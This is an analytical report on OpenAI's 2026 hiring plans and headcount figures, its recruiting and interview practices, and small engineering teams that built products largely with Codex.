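Tangermann thought money was the real motive. He pointed out that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter, planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres, and had just announced advertising in ChatGPT, which Altman had called a last resort in 2024. A month earlier, Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo urging them to improve ChatGPT as competitors gained ground. The Decoder was more cautious, saying that critics might see AI as a convenient story for a company trying to limit personnel costs.

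Tangermann showed that OpenAI had a financial reason to slow hiring, but he cited no document or source connecting that reason to the decision. The two motives are also compatible, since a company can be short of money and also expect AI to take over some of its work.

Altman also had a commercial reason to credit AI. OpenAI sells the tools that are supposed to let companies manage with fewer people, and the audience was full of possible customers. In a commentary that Rogelberg cites, David Stout, who runs the AI company webAI, argued that technology founders are under pressure to justify their enormous investments in AI and that many respond with stories about mass job losses. A promise to slow OpenAI's own hiring would make such a story more convincing, whether or not Altman meant it.

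Stellar Moments noted a tension between Altman's answers on hiring and on the Jevons paradox, commenting that a future with more people doing engineering does not guarantee that today's engineers keep their jobs. Both answers can be right if most of the new software is written outside large technology companies, by people who do not think of themselves as engineers. Altman had similarly predicted that most people would use software made for one person or a small group.

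### Altman's later remarks

In February, less than a month after the town hall, Altman told CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit that there was "some AI washing", meaning that companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said he did not know what share of layoffs this accounted for. He added that AI was also displacing some workers, and he expected the effect to become "palpable" within a few years. OpenAI was not announcing layoffs, but outsiders have similar difficulty telling whether it would have slowed hiring without AI.

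In March, Fortune (2026) reported Altman's warning that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment". By May he sounded more optimistic. He told Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reported that he still thought some kinds of work, including customer support, would largely disappear. Webull carried his remark that the wider risk "still may" materialise.

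One reason Altman gave for the change came from his own experience. He had tried letting AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with some replies labelled as coming from "Sam's AI", but had gone back to answering them himself. He concluded that the "human part" of work was harder to automate than he had believed. In April he had told Collison that he messaged a few hundred colleagues a day without using an agent.

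In May, Altman admitted that he had overestimated how quickly AI would reduce the need for people. He was talking about the whole economy, so this does not show that he was wrong about OpenAI, but his January plan relied on the same kind of forecast.

Altman's most specific later comment on OpenAI's size seems to have come in the April conversation with Collison. A list of figures published with the transcript gives his desired headcount in five years as 200, where 100 is the headcount at the time. Doubling in five years means growing by about 15% a year. Starting from the 4,500 employees reported in March, OpenAI would add an average of 75 people a month and reach 9,000 in 2031. Either rate would be a dramatic slowdown. But OpenAI reportedly plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which would complete more than three-quarters of the five-year increase.

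## The March 2026 plan for 8,000 employees and the staff numbers that followed

On 21 March 2026, less than eight weeks after the town hall, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year, up from about 4,500. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026).

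OpenAI was also recruiting "technical ambassadors", employees who help business customers use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* suggested that much of the hiring was for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside a customer's own systems, because such a product needs developers working at the customer's site. OpenAI had been losing business customers to Anthropic, according to card-payment data cited in Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

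The target of 8,000 comes from two anonymous people, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it. The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the story, and its later announcements about acquisitions and new businesses give no total for the end of 2026.

The company's office leases make their account more believable. In March OpenAI agreed to sublease about 280,000 square feet at Dropbox's former headquarters in San Francisco, bringing its space in the city to more than 1 million square feet, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI inks another Mission Bay lease* (2026). It had reportedly been looking at the building earlier in the year, so the search began within weeks of Altman's statement, or earlier. News of five buildings in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, followed later in March. They have 439,000 square feet and room for 1,800 to 2,200 workers, according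 to The Real Deal's *OpenAI grabs more Bay Area space in Richmond* (2026).

Those capacities imply 200 to 244 square feet per worker. At the same density, 1 million square feet in San Francisco would hold 4,100 to 5,000 people. OpenAI had therefore rented room for roughly 5,900 to 7,200 people in the two cities, plus 544 in London, which is most of the planned 8,000. But companies often rent offices years before they fill them, so the leases are better evidence of how large OpenAI expected to become than of when it would reach that size.

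### How fast 8,000 would be

Adding 3,500 people in the 285 days from 21 March to 31 December means a net gain of about 12 a day, a figure that Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* attributes to the Financial Times. That is about 17 per weekday, or about 374 a month.

OpenAI had been adding about 167 people a month since mid-2025. To meet the plan at a constant pace, it would have to more than double that rate immediately. If the rate instead rose steadily from 167, it would have to reach about 580 a month by December.

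Annualised percentage growth would also rise, from 72% in the nine months before the plan to about 109% under it, calculated as (8,000 ÷ 4,500)^(365/285) − 1. OpenAI last grew that fast between September 2024 and June 2025, when it had less than half as many employees.

These figures are net of departures. If between 10% and 30% of the staff quit in a year, as French-Owen's account implies, OpenAI would lose roughly 500 to 1,500 people while growing from 4,500 to 8,000. It would therefore have to hire 4,000 to 5,000 people, or 14 to 18 a day, including weekends.

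### The plan and Altman's statement

The March plan for 8,000 employees contradicts Altman's statement if he meant either that OpenAI would add fewer people each month or that its percentage growth would fall. The thresholds for those two readings, adjusted from late January 2027 to 31 December 2026, are about 6,100 and 6,900 employees, both well below 8,000.

He may instead have meant that OpenAI would be smaller than it would have been without AI. This can't be ruled out, because no hiring plan from before January has become public to compare with the March plan. The closest substitute is a set of investor documents from late 2025, which allowed for about 2,000 more employees a year at the average share award. Growing from roughly 4,000 employees at the end of 2025 to 8,000 a year later would mean adding about 4,000, twice as many. This suggests that OpenAI expanded its hiring plans over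 the winter, although it may have intended all along to hire more people with smaller awards.

Revenue offers some support for Altman. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts annualised revenue at $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in July 2026. Revenue had doubled five months before the target date for doubling the staff, so OpenAI was on course to earn more per employee than in 2025 even if it met the hiring target. But a software company can also earn more per employee because more customers pay for the same product, so the comparison does not show that AI was doing work that OpenAI would otherwise have hired people to do.

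The mix of jobs in the plan only partly fits Altman's reasoning. Because Codex was still weak outside programming, OpenAI might sensibly have hired salespeople and held back on programmers. But the plan also included engineers and researchers. Altman had given no start date for the slowdown, so he could have meant it to begin after a last round of hiring, in which case he left out something most of his audience would have wanted to know.

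### Headcounts after March

Very few dated figures for OpenAI's total staff have appeared since the Financial Times story, and none of them is a reliable new count.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | roughly 4,500 | The Information | Same number as the Financial Times five days earlier |
| End of March | 8,532 | Revelio Labs | Profile-based estimate that includes contractors |
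| 22 April | 2,659 | Unify | Same total as in July 2025 |
| End of June | 10,021 | Revelio Labs | Profile-based estimate that includes contractors |
| 16 July | roughly 4,500 | The Information | Unchanged since March |

The last row could easily mislead. If OpenAI really had 4,500 employees in both March and July, it did not grow for almost four months, a sharper slowdown than Altman promised. It would then have needed to add about 21 people a day for the rest of the year to reach 8,000.

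But the July number is probably left over from March, because The Information's July page repeats the March version's short list of facts word for word. The list says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, "spends most of his time writing code", a line that also appears in the Palazzolo and Muppidi version of November 2025. But in early April, Brockman took charge of the product organisation while Fidji Simo was on medical leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

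Unify has a worse version of the same problem. Its April 2026 page mentions OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which closed that spring, alongside a staff total that had not changed in nine months.

Revelio's estimates are far too high as a count of employees but may still show the direction of change. In Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, year-over-year growth rises every quarter, from 44% in the second quarter of 2025 to 76% in the second quarter of 2026. Revelio's growth rate roughly matches that of the press figures in the one recent quarter where they can be compared. Revelio's count rose 14.5% between the end of December and the end of March, and the press figures rose 12.5%, from roughly 4,000 to about 4,500.

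Revelio's count rose 17.5% in the second quarter. If OpenAI's workforce grew at the same rate from 4,500, it reached about 5,300 by the end of June. A steady pace towards 8,000 would have required about 5,700 by then. This evidence is shaky, but it suggests that OpenAI was growing faster than in 2025 and more slowly than it had planned.

Revelio's breakdown by type of job is harder to believe. Revelio counts 3,427 people in sales and marketing and calls this the fastest-growing group. But Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer until April, had expanded the sales, customer support, developer relations and partnerships teams from 50 people to more than 700, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). The two categories don't match exactly, and OpenAI had some marketing staff outside Lightcap's teams, but that isn't enough to explain a fivefold difference. At about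 700 people, the commercial side would also be only about a sixth of the company, which makes a plan to hire many more salespeople easier to understand.

### Job postings

Job postings, a second indicator, rose steeply. Revelio counts both new postings and those still active at the end of each period.

| Period | New postings per month | Active postings at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 69 | 144 |
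| 2024 | 140 | 205 |
| 2025 | 245 | 736 |
| January to June 2026 | 456 | 1,649 |

OpenAI published 2,737 new job postings in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 2,943 it published in all of 2025. This suggests that it did not dramatically slow its hiring in January, though in theory it could have advertised widely and hired very selectively.

The growth in active postings suggests that OpenAI was struggling to fill jobs as quickly as it advertised them. In 2025 it added 2,943 postings and the number of active ones rose by 531, so 2,412 closed, or 201 a month. In the first half of 2026 it added 2,737 and the number of active ones rose by 913, so 1,824 closed, or 304 a month. New postings per month rose by 86% between the two periods, while closures per month rose by 51%. Some postings close because the company cancels the job, so 304 a month may overstate the number of jobs it filled.

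*OpenAI hiring trends*, from the job-board tracking site FirstIn, lists 749 open roles across 33 teams on 21 August. This is less than half of Revelio's June figure. However, the two firms collect postings separately and may treat duplicates and old listings differently, and FirstIn gives no earlier count, so the difference is not good evidence that hiring collapsed over the summer. FirstIn's figure does show that OpenAI was still recruiting for hundreds of jobs in late August.

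FirstIn's list of the oldest postings also shows why open roles are a poor guide to vacancies. An advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher for two years. FirstIn comments that a role stays open for months when the standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts the job. But OpenAI grew so much during those years that these are more likely to be standing advertisements, through which it hires one person after another.

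### Acquisitions and the services business

OpenAI also gained staff by buying companies. In March it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI agents, and Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. On 2 April it announced the purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show. In November it agreed to buy Pierre Computer Company, whose software already handled file browsing and code review in Codex. That deal still needed regulatory approval, so Pierre's staff may not join before the end of the year.

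OpenAI bought these mostly small companies for their products or for a few specialists, and has not published how many employees came with them. Those employees probably account for at most a small part of the 3,500.

The larger question is how to count the OpenAI Deployment Company, a services business that OpenAI launched in May with more than $4 billion in capital. Its staff are mainly forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation and build AI systems for it. At the launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that would bring about 150 of these engineers and other specialists. The purchase needed regulatory approval, which was expected to take some months, according to Techzine's *OpenAI launches Deployment Company to build and deploy AI systems*. In July the business agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would take it to "hundreds" of forward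 deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

It is unclear whether the 8,000 includes these people. OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it, so an official filing for the whole group would probably count them. But the business also has outside investors, and Tech2's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro to expand enterprise AI adoption* describes it as a standalone unit. The two anonymous sources gave their figure two months before the launch, when OpenAI was still negotiating with private equity firms about such a joint venture, so they may not have been including its staff.

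Tomoro's 150 people equal only about 4% of the planned increase, and a services business of 500 would equal a seventh of it. But the Deployment Company's work overlaps with that of the technical ambassadors, since both groups help corporate customers use OpenAI's products. If OpenAI moved some of the planned ambassador jobs into the Deployment Company, OpenAI's own payroll could finish the year below 8,000 without any change in how many people it hired overall.

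### Closed projects and departures

OpenAI was cutting back its projects while planning to hire thousands of people. In March Simo told staff that the company would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests". It closed the app for Sora, its video generator, and scaled back its Atlas web browser and its work on hardware.

Closing a project reduces headcount only if the people on it leave. Headcount did not change in the one case with a known team size, because OpenAI for Science, a group of about ten people working on AI tools for researchers, joined the Codex team in April. Engineers from a cancelled consumer app can also fill jobs elsewhere that OpenAI would otherwise have advertised. The closures may therefore have reduced the need for new hires by a few hundred people at most, but no source gives a number.

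Departures among senior staff attracted far more attention. 凤凰网 counted at least 11 executives and project leaders who left between April and mid-July. Three of them announced their departures in a single week in July: Simo, the safety systems head Johannes Heidecke, and Joshua Achiam, who had been at OpenAI for almost nine years. Three leaders of Stargate, the company's data centre programme, went to Meta. By August the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was also leaving after less than a year. She was one of four prominent women hired to build up the commercial side, of whom only Sarah Friar was still in her job (Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026)).

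The loss of eleven people barely affected headcount, since OpenAI needed to add more than that every day to meet its target. It was also replacing many of those who left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes more to strategy than to the usual movement of AI staff between companies, and reported that Dali Rajic of the security company Wiz would take over Dresser's role. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier in the year hired Colin Fleming, the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow, and Ruoming Pang, a researcher whom Meta had reportedly recruited with a package worth over $200 million.

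The departures could still affect hiring indirectly, because Simo and Dresser ran the parts of the company that were supposed to grow, and new managers often review the plans they inherit. Dresser had also told staff in the spring that capacity, not demand, was the main limit on sales to businesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. If she meant computing capacity, extra salespeople would have added little revenue until OpenAI had more chips.

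### Whether OpenAI can reach 8,000

The available evidence allows rough projections, but it is not enough to determine whether OpenAI will end 2026 with 8,000 employees. Each row below starts from 4,500 people on 21 March and assumes that one trend continued until 31 December. The two rows based on postings assume that net growth rose from its 2025 average of about 155 people a month in proportion to Revelio's counts.

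| Assumption | Added per month | Headcount on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Same monthly pace as in late 2025 | 167 | 6,100 |
| Growth in line with closed postings | 234 | 6,700 |
| Same percentage growth as in late 2025 | 254 on average | 6,900 |
| Growth in line with new postings | 288 | 7,200 |
| Growth in line with Revelio's headcount for April to June | 298 on average | 7,300 |
| The reported target | 374 | 8,000 |

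The three projections based on data from 2026 fall between 6,700 and 7,300. At any of these totals, OpenAI would have added at least as many people per month as before but missed its target of 8,000. The projections are not independent, since they all use Revelio's data, and a large acquisition or a burst of hiring in the autumn could push the total to 8,000. But OpenAI looks more likely to miss the target than to meet it.

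Hiring may also have slowed sharply in the second half of the year, which the staff numbers published so far would not show. If OpenAI had about 5,300 employees at the end of June, it would have had to add 450 a month from July to reach 8,000. To finish below 6,100, which would make the most natural reading of Altman's statement true, it would have had to add fewer than about 130 a month. The latest news fits either outcome. On 6 December PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of attracting more users, which could mean hiring more salespeople or spending less on staff.

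## Changes to recruiting and job interviews

At the town hall, Altman discussed how OpenAI chooses its staff as well as how many people it hires. He wanted engineering candidates to use AI to finish weeks of work in 10 to 20 minutes. If OpenAI expected each engineer to do much more with AI, it had good reason to test for that skill. But most engineering candidates in the first half of 2026 seem to have faced ordinary coding tests without AI.

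### The interview process before 2026

OpenAI's *Interview guide* is undated, but its stages broadly match descriptions from 2025:

1. Recruiters review the application and résumé, typically within a week.
2. The candidate talks to a recruiter or the hiring manager about past work, motivations and goals.
3. The candidate takes one or more skills tests, such as programming alongside an interviewer, a take-home project or a technical exam.
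4. Four to six people interview the candidate for four to six hours in total, over one or two days. These interviews take place by video unless the candidate prefers to visit the San Francisco office.
5. OpenAI decides within a week, sometimes after asking for references.

The waits alone could add up to about a month. *OpenAI’s Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by a company that runs practice interviews, puts the whole process at six to eight weeks.

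OpenAI wanted both experts and people with "high potential", by which it meant those who had learned a new field quickly and produced results in it. It said that credentials were not decisive. In engineering interviews, it looked for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, fast performance and thorough tests. In July 2025, its recruiters told applicants that they cared less about a correct answer than about how the candidate had reached it. OpenAI (2025) also suggested practising aloud with ChatGPT.

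Accounts of the tests' difficulty vary. According to a careers page at the University of Miami (2025), the first test for engineers was an hour-long online exercise of easy to medium difficulty. According to advice published by Harvard University (2025), the coding questions were "very, very hard" and the interviews were more about coding than research. Both may be accurate, since teams at OpenAI chose their own tests.

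### What changed in 2026

Altman seems to have been describing an interview format he wanted, though Stellar Moments presented it as OpenAI's new engineering interview. None of the later accounts from managers and candidates matches it. Semafor had reported a similar format in September 2025 at Brex, a financial technology company that was asking candidates to build an entire product with AI in a short time.

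*Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026) reported in March that the company was starting to test job candidates for AI literacy, but only as a pilot. The report drew on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, head of engineering for ChatGPT. It does not explain what the test involved.

Choudhry also described a new interview that was already in use. Without preparation, candidates work with the interviewers on a problem that calls for a product built around AI, discussing what the product should do and which systems it would need. Choudhry said this was a very good way to assess engineering judgement, ability to collaborate and intuition about AI models. The description does not suggest that candidates build anything with Codex, so a person could do well by understanding what models are good at without being especially skilled at directing an agent.

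OpenAI also made a change to its interviews that had little to do with AI. It writes its iPhone app in the programming language Swift, and it had been rejecting good engineers who knew an older language, Objective-C, much better. It began letting them interview in Objective-C, reasoning that a good engineer can learn a new language quickly.

Candidates' own accounts describe fairly conventional tests. The table lists the tasks reported in anonymous reviews on the job site Glassdoor.

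| Posted in 2026 | Role | Tasks reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Software engineer | Finding faults in code, in at least two parts; system design |
| 17 March | Early-career software engineer | Online test; designing and writing a working program with tests |
| 26 May | Software engineer | A coding problem in five parts; system design |
| 9 June | Software engineer | A puzzle about a grid of numbers; system design |
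| 9 June | Software engineer, Dublin | Designing a data cache and a system for developers' machines |
| 1 July | Research scientist | Four hour-long coding rounds before the final stage |

None of these reviewers mentions using AI. One reviewer in Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2026) said that candidates "need fast coding", which suggests that they write the code themselves rather than having an agent write it. Glassdoor's reviews of early-career and research interviews describe similar exercises. Six anonymous people, none of whom received an offer, are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they would probably have mentioned it if OpenAI had asked them to complete two weeks' work in 20 minutes.

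*OpenAI's Interview Process & Questions* states more explicitly that OpenAI strictly prohibits AI in interviews. The guide draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers but shows no publication date, so the rule could predate Altman's remarks. A more recent account suggests the same is true across the industry. After 57 interviews at 11 companies, the researcher who blogs as alisawuffles advised others in *Notes on the Industry Job Search* to practise with AI assistance "completely off", because that is how interviews work.

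Most engineering candidates therefore probably could not use Codex in OpenAI's interviews up to mid-2026, and there is no sign that any had to, except possibly in the literacy pilot. The reviews end in early July, so OpenAI may have changed its rules since. It does not appear to have published an applicant policy like Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, which asks candidates to be open about using AI and to use it to refine their ideas, not replace them.

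OpenAI did look for experience with AI tools in other ways. In its advertisement for a software engineer on the Codex team, it asked for experience with AI-assisted programming and a strong sense of that method's strengths and weaknesses. This requirement is unsurprising for people who build such a tool, and it is little evidence of what OpenAI expected from engineers on other teams.

The clearest new step of 2026 is an interview about candidates' values. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, reported on 5 October that applicants to the marketing and human resources teams would discuss how they would contribute to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI is training employees to conduct these interviews for teams other than their own. The company said it wanted to see how candidates weigh trade-offs and that it welcomed scepticism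 and disagreement. Forlini linked the pilot to OpenAI's rapid growth, which made a consistent standard across teams more useful.

### Coding puzzles and AI agents

The grid puzzle that one candidate described in June shows why AI is a problem for traditional interviews. The task is to find, say, the fourth-smallest number in a square grid where every row and column is in ascending order. Take a grid with the rows 2, 6, 9; 3, 7, 12; and 5, 10, 14. One method is to guess a value and count how many numbers are no larger:

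- Guess 8, halfway between the smallest and largest numbers. Five numbers are no larger, so the answer is at most 8.
- Guess 5. Only three numbers are no larger, so the answer is above 5.
- Guess 7, then 6. Five numbers are no larger than 7 and four are no larger than 6, so the answer is 6.

This is wasteful for nine numbers but very fast for a million, because the ordering lets a program skip most of the grid. A candidate who works this out alone shows real skill, but an AI agent can write and explain the program in seconds.

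Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are strong engineers, and that without AI 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones solve the puzzle. Then 40 strong and 10 weak applicants pass, so 80% of those who pass are strong. If everyone has an agent, perhaps 49 strong and 48 weak applicants pass. Only 51% of those who pass are strong, which is hardly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

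Short puzzles had weaknesses before AI, too. The candidate in June recognised the problem from solving it on a practice site a few days earlier, so the interviewer was partly testing memory.

A longer task done with an agent can restore some of the lost information. For example, an interviewer who asks for a working appointment system for a clinic can watch which requirements the candidate settles first, how they divide the work, and whether they check what happens when two patients book the same slot. The interviewer can also see whether the candidate notices the agent's mistakes. These are closer to the skills Altman recommended to a student at the town hall, which were initiative, good ideas, resilience and adaptability rather than programming.

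The finished product is a poor measure of the candidate because the agent may have done nearly all the work, and two candidates who give it the same instructions can get different results. Twenty minutes is also too short to learn whether the code will still be manageable after months of changes. At Brex in 2025, part of the challenge for candidates was correcting the glaring errors AI made in longer projects. As agents make fewer such errors, a task of the same size reveals less about the candidate, so the company has to keep finding harder tasks.

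Employers also have good reason to test people without AI. An engineer who cannot program unaided may fail to notice when an agent's plausible code is wrong, and employers can teach a new tool more easily than sound judgement. Some applicants have also had less access to expensive AI tools than others. The software company Datadog lets candidates use AI to prepare a résumé but limits it during interviews, so that interviewers see the candidate's own skills and experience. SandboxAQ takes a middle position in *Candidates Using AI Tools in Interviews* and wants to see how people solve problems both with and without AI.

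Testing candidates both with and without AI is probably best, although it would lengthen a process that already ends with four to six hours of interviews. A ban on AI is hard to enforce in video interviews because candidates can keep a second screen out of view. Choudhry said office visits were more common for senior candidates, so cheating is likely to be hardest to detect among junior ones, who also have less of a track record for OpenAI to check.

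### Who runs recruiting

In July 2025 OpenAI's head of recruiting was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an AI specialist who had led the company's work on catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he spent three months between the two jobs as an intern, programming every day on a healthcare project.

Liz Wamai became OpenAI's head of recruiting in June 2026. She had spent more than three years at Netflix and before that recruited for Meta, Bloomberg and several banks, including Goldman Sachs. Choosing a career recruiter fits OpenAI's plan to hire thousands of people, though the company would have needed a head of recruiting even if it were growing slowly.

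OpenAI was also hiring more recruiters. Its job advertisement *Recruiter, Go To Market* was for someone to recruit for the teams that bring products to customers, and OpenAI described those teams as "scaling rapidly". *Principal Recruiter, Strategic AI Talent* was for someone to work on a small number of unusually important research hires. Both advertisements were online in June, five months after Altman announced the slowdown.

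In OpenAI's *Event Replay*, posted in February 2026, Selena Ma, head of recruiting programmes, said that the company's recruiters read résumés themselves, usually for between 30 seconds and a minute. She had used ChatGPT to rehearse for her own OpenAI interviews and encouraged applicants to do the same.

### The roles OpenAI wanted to fill

OpenAI's job advertisements are consistent with the mix of roles in the March plan. The company sought recruiters for its commercial teams and engineers in Tokyo to help customers adopt Codex. These engineers would often use the agent in their own work, according to the advertisement. OpenAI was also still looking for programmers and researchers. The ten longest-open jobs that FirstIn listed in August were all technical roles in San Francisco.

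Forlini counted 830 open roles in early October and put OpenAI's staff at "roughly 8,000". If the staff figure is current, OpenAI met its year-end target almost three months early, and the projections based on the first half of the year were much too low. OpenAI would have had to add about 850 employees a month to grow from an estimated 5,300 at the end of June to 8,000 in early October.

That is a startling pace, and the article gives no source for the number. It may be the March target reported as a count, or it may include Deployment Company staff. But the reporter had been in touch with OpenAI that day, so the figure is better evidence than the undated count of 4,500 that was still circulating in July. The figure makes it considerably more likely that OpenAI reached its target, and less likely that hiring slowed in any ordinary sense.

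Choudhry said that OpenAI wanted both very senior and very junior engineers, invested heavily in internships and graduate hiring, and later gave many interns permanent jobs. Altman's reasoning might suggest less demand for beginners, since agents can do many of the simple programming tasks that companies used to give them. Ma's team also ran a residency, a paid six-month placement that can lead to a permanent job. She cited a former chef who had become a software engineer as an example of how skills can transfer between careers.

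Cost is one possible reason for hiring junior staff. According to an anonymous post that Forlini cited, OpenAI offered an engineer with six years of experience $935,000 a year, including shares. Recent graduates are probably cheaper to hire, and some may have used AI tools throughout their training.

OpenAI has not published how many interns, residents or graduates it hired in 2026, so their share of recruitment could have fallen even though the programmes continued. The junior people it wanted were also far from typical. Choudhry singled out small groups of recent graduates who had started companies together, and said that OpenAI relied heavily on personal networks, especially for leadership roles. Demand for such people is weak evidence about the prospects of ordinary computer science graduates, but it suggests that AI had not yet removed OpenAI's need for junior engineers.

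## Small engineering teams building software with Codex

OpenAI's most concrete evidence that AI lets fewer people do more comes from four products that small teams built in 2025 and early 2026. People who worked on them have reported team sizes and schedules and, in most cases, described what they still had to do themselves.

| Project | Team | Time to build | Share of code from Codex | Starting point |
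|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Codex release | 8 engineers and 9 others | 7 weeks | No figure | New product |
| Sora for Android | 4 engineers | 28 days | About 85% | Existing iPhone app |
| Data agent | 2 engineers | 3 months | More than 70% | Existing data platform |
| "Harness" experiment | 3 engineers, later 7 | 5 months | All | Empty repository |

### The first Codex release

OpenAI was building products with small teams before it had Codex. French-Owen worked on the first release of Codex, in May 2025. His team had eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market managers and a project manager, according to Shibu, and launched Codex seven weeks after writing the first line of code.

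Long hours explain part of that speed. Gizmodo, citing French-Owen's essay, reported that the team worked most nights until 11 or midnight and that he was back at the office at 7 a.m. People who work 80 hours a week can fit 14 ordinary weeks into seven. OpenAI's programmers already had other AI tools, but Codex was still unfinished, so it cannot be the main reason the team was so small. Altman also preferred small teams on principle, which may partly explain the size of later teams at OpenAI.

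### Sora for Android

In October 2025 OpenAI had a popular iPhone app for its video generator, Sora, but only a small internal prototype for Android. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes how four engineers turned the prototype into a public app. Hum and Marsan estimate that Codex wrote 85% of the code, and that such an app would normally take many engineers several months.

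OpenAI kept the team small because of Brooks's law, the computer architect Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A team of n people has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so four engineers form 6 pairs and twelve form 66. If Codex lets four engineers do the programming of twelve, they also avoid most of the coordination that twelve would need.

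The engineers designed the app's architecture, wrote the sign-in system and basic network code, and built a few complete features for Codex to imitate. They had tried telling Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone code in one go. The result technically worked, but it was unreliable and unpleasant to use, so they quickly gave up on that approach. For larger changes, they had Codex summarise the relevant code, corrected its summary, and settled on a written plan before programming began. They tested the app themselves because Codex could not open it on a phone and notice that scrolling felt wrong.

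The engineers ran several Codex sessions at once, so they always had something to review. Hum and Marsan found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to making decisions, giving feedback and combining changes. The 85% figure therefore does not measure how much faster they worked. If people wrote 15% of the code, the app contained 6.7 times as much code as they typed, but they spent more time directing and reviewing than typing.

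The project was also unusually well suited to an agent. The iPhone app had already settled most questions about what the Android version should do, and Codex is good at translating code between programming languages. OpenAI shut Sora down on 26 April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch, so the app provides no evidence about the cost of maintaining such code over several years.

*Building and Scaling Codex*, a second-hand account from ZenML, suggests similar savings on OpenAI's Atlas browser. It reports that tasks that once took two or three engineers two to three weeks later took one engineer a week, or one engineer-week instead of four to nine. But its numbers may not be exact, because it also puts the Sora team at two or three engineers, while Hum and Marsan say four.

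### The data agent

OpenAI's data agent answers employees' questions about company data, such as how revenue differs between countries. Finding the right table among 70,000 datasets had been one of the slowest parts of an analysis, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that two engineers built the agent in three months and that Codex wrote more than 70% of its code.

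People supplied much of the knowledge that makes the answers reliable. Experts described what the tables contain and where they can be misread. The team also wrote database queries by hand, with known correct results, and checks the agent's answers against them. Tang said the model tended to be overconfident and start its analysis with the wrong table, so the team instructed it to spend longer checking the alternatives.

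The two engineers also built on a data platform that Tang's larger group already ran, and the agent still needs all of it. The figure of two therefore covers only the people who added the agent to a system that others maintain.

The agent may save its users more labour than it saved its builders. Tang's team estimated that it saves two to four hours per query. But Tang thought the greater benefit was that people could now do analyses they could not have done before. Multiplying the estimate by the number of queries would therefore overstate the labour saved, because nobody would have spent hours on those analyses without the agent.

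### The experiment without hand-written code

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and propose changes to it through pull requests, which colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the official version. In late August 2025, OpenAI engineers started an empty repository for an internal productivity tool and decided that nobody would write any of its code by hand. In February, Lopopolo (2026) reported in *Harness engineering* that the project had about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside the company. A harness here is the set of tools, documents and automatic checks that surround an agent.

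By February, Codex could take a task from start to finish in this repository:

1. An engineer breaks a goal into small pieces and describes one of them in a prompt. It might be a bug to fix, or a requirement that a service start in under 800 milliseconds.
2. Codex reads a guide of about 100 lines, which points to more detailed documents in the repository.
3. It starts its own copy of the product, reproduces the bug and writes a fix. It then checks the fix by operating the product in a browser and reading its logs.
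4. It opens a pull request, reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it too. It keeps revising until they find nothing more to correct.
5. It merges the change. A person may review the code first but does not have to, and Codex turns to the engineers only when a decision needs human judgement.

Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

Progress was slower than expected at first because Codex lacked the tools and information it needed. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. They also tried putting all their instructions in one long file, but it left less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a short guide and an organised folder of designs, plans and quality grades. If the team settled something in a chat, someone had to add it to the repository so that Codex could use it.

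The team also divided each part of the product into a fixed series of layers, and automatic checks reject code that connects them in the wrong direction. Lopopolo notes that companies usually postpone such rules until they have hundreds of engineers.

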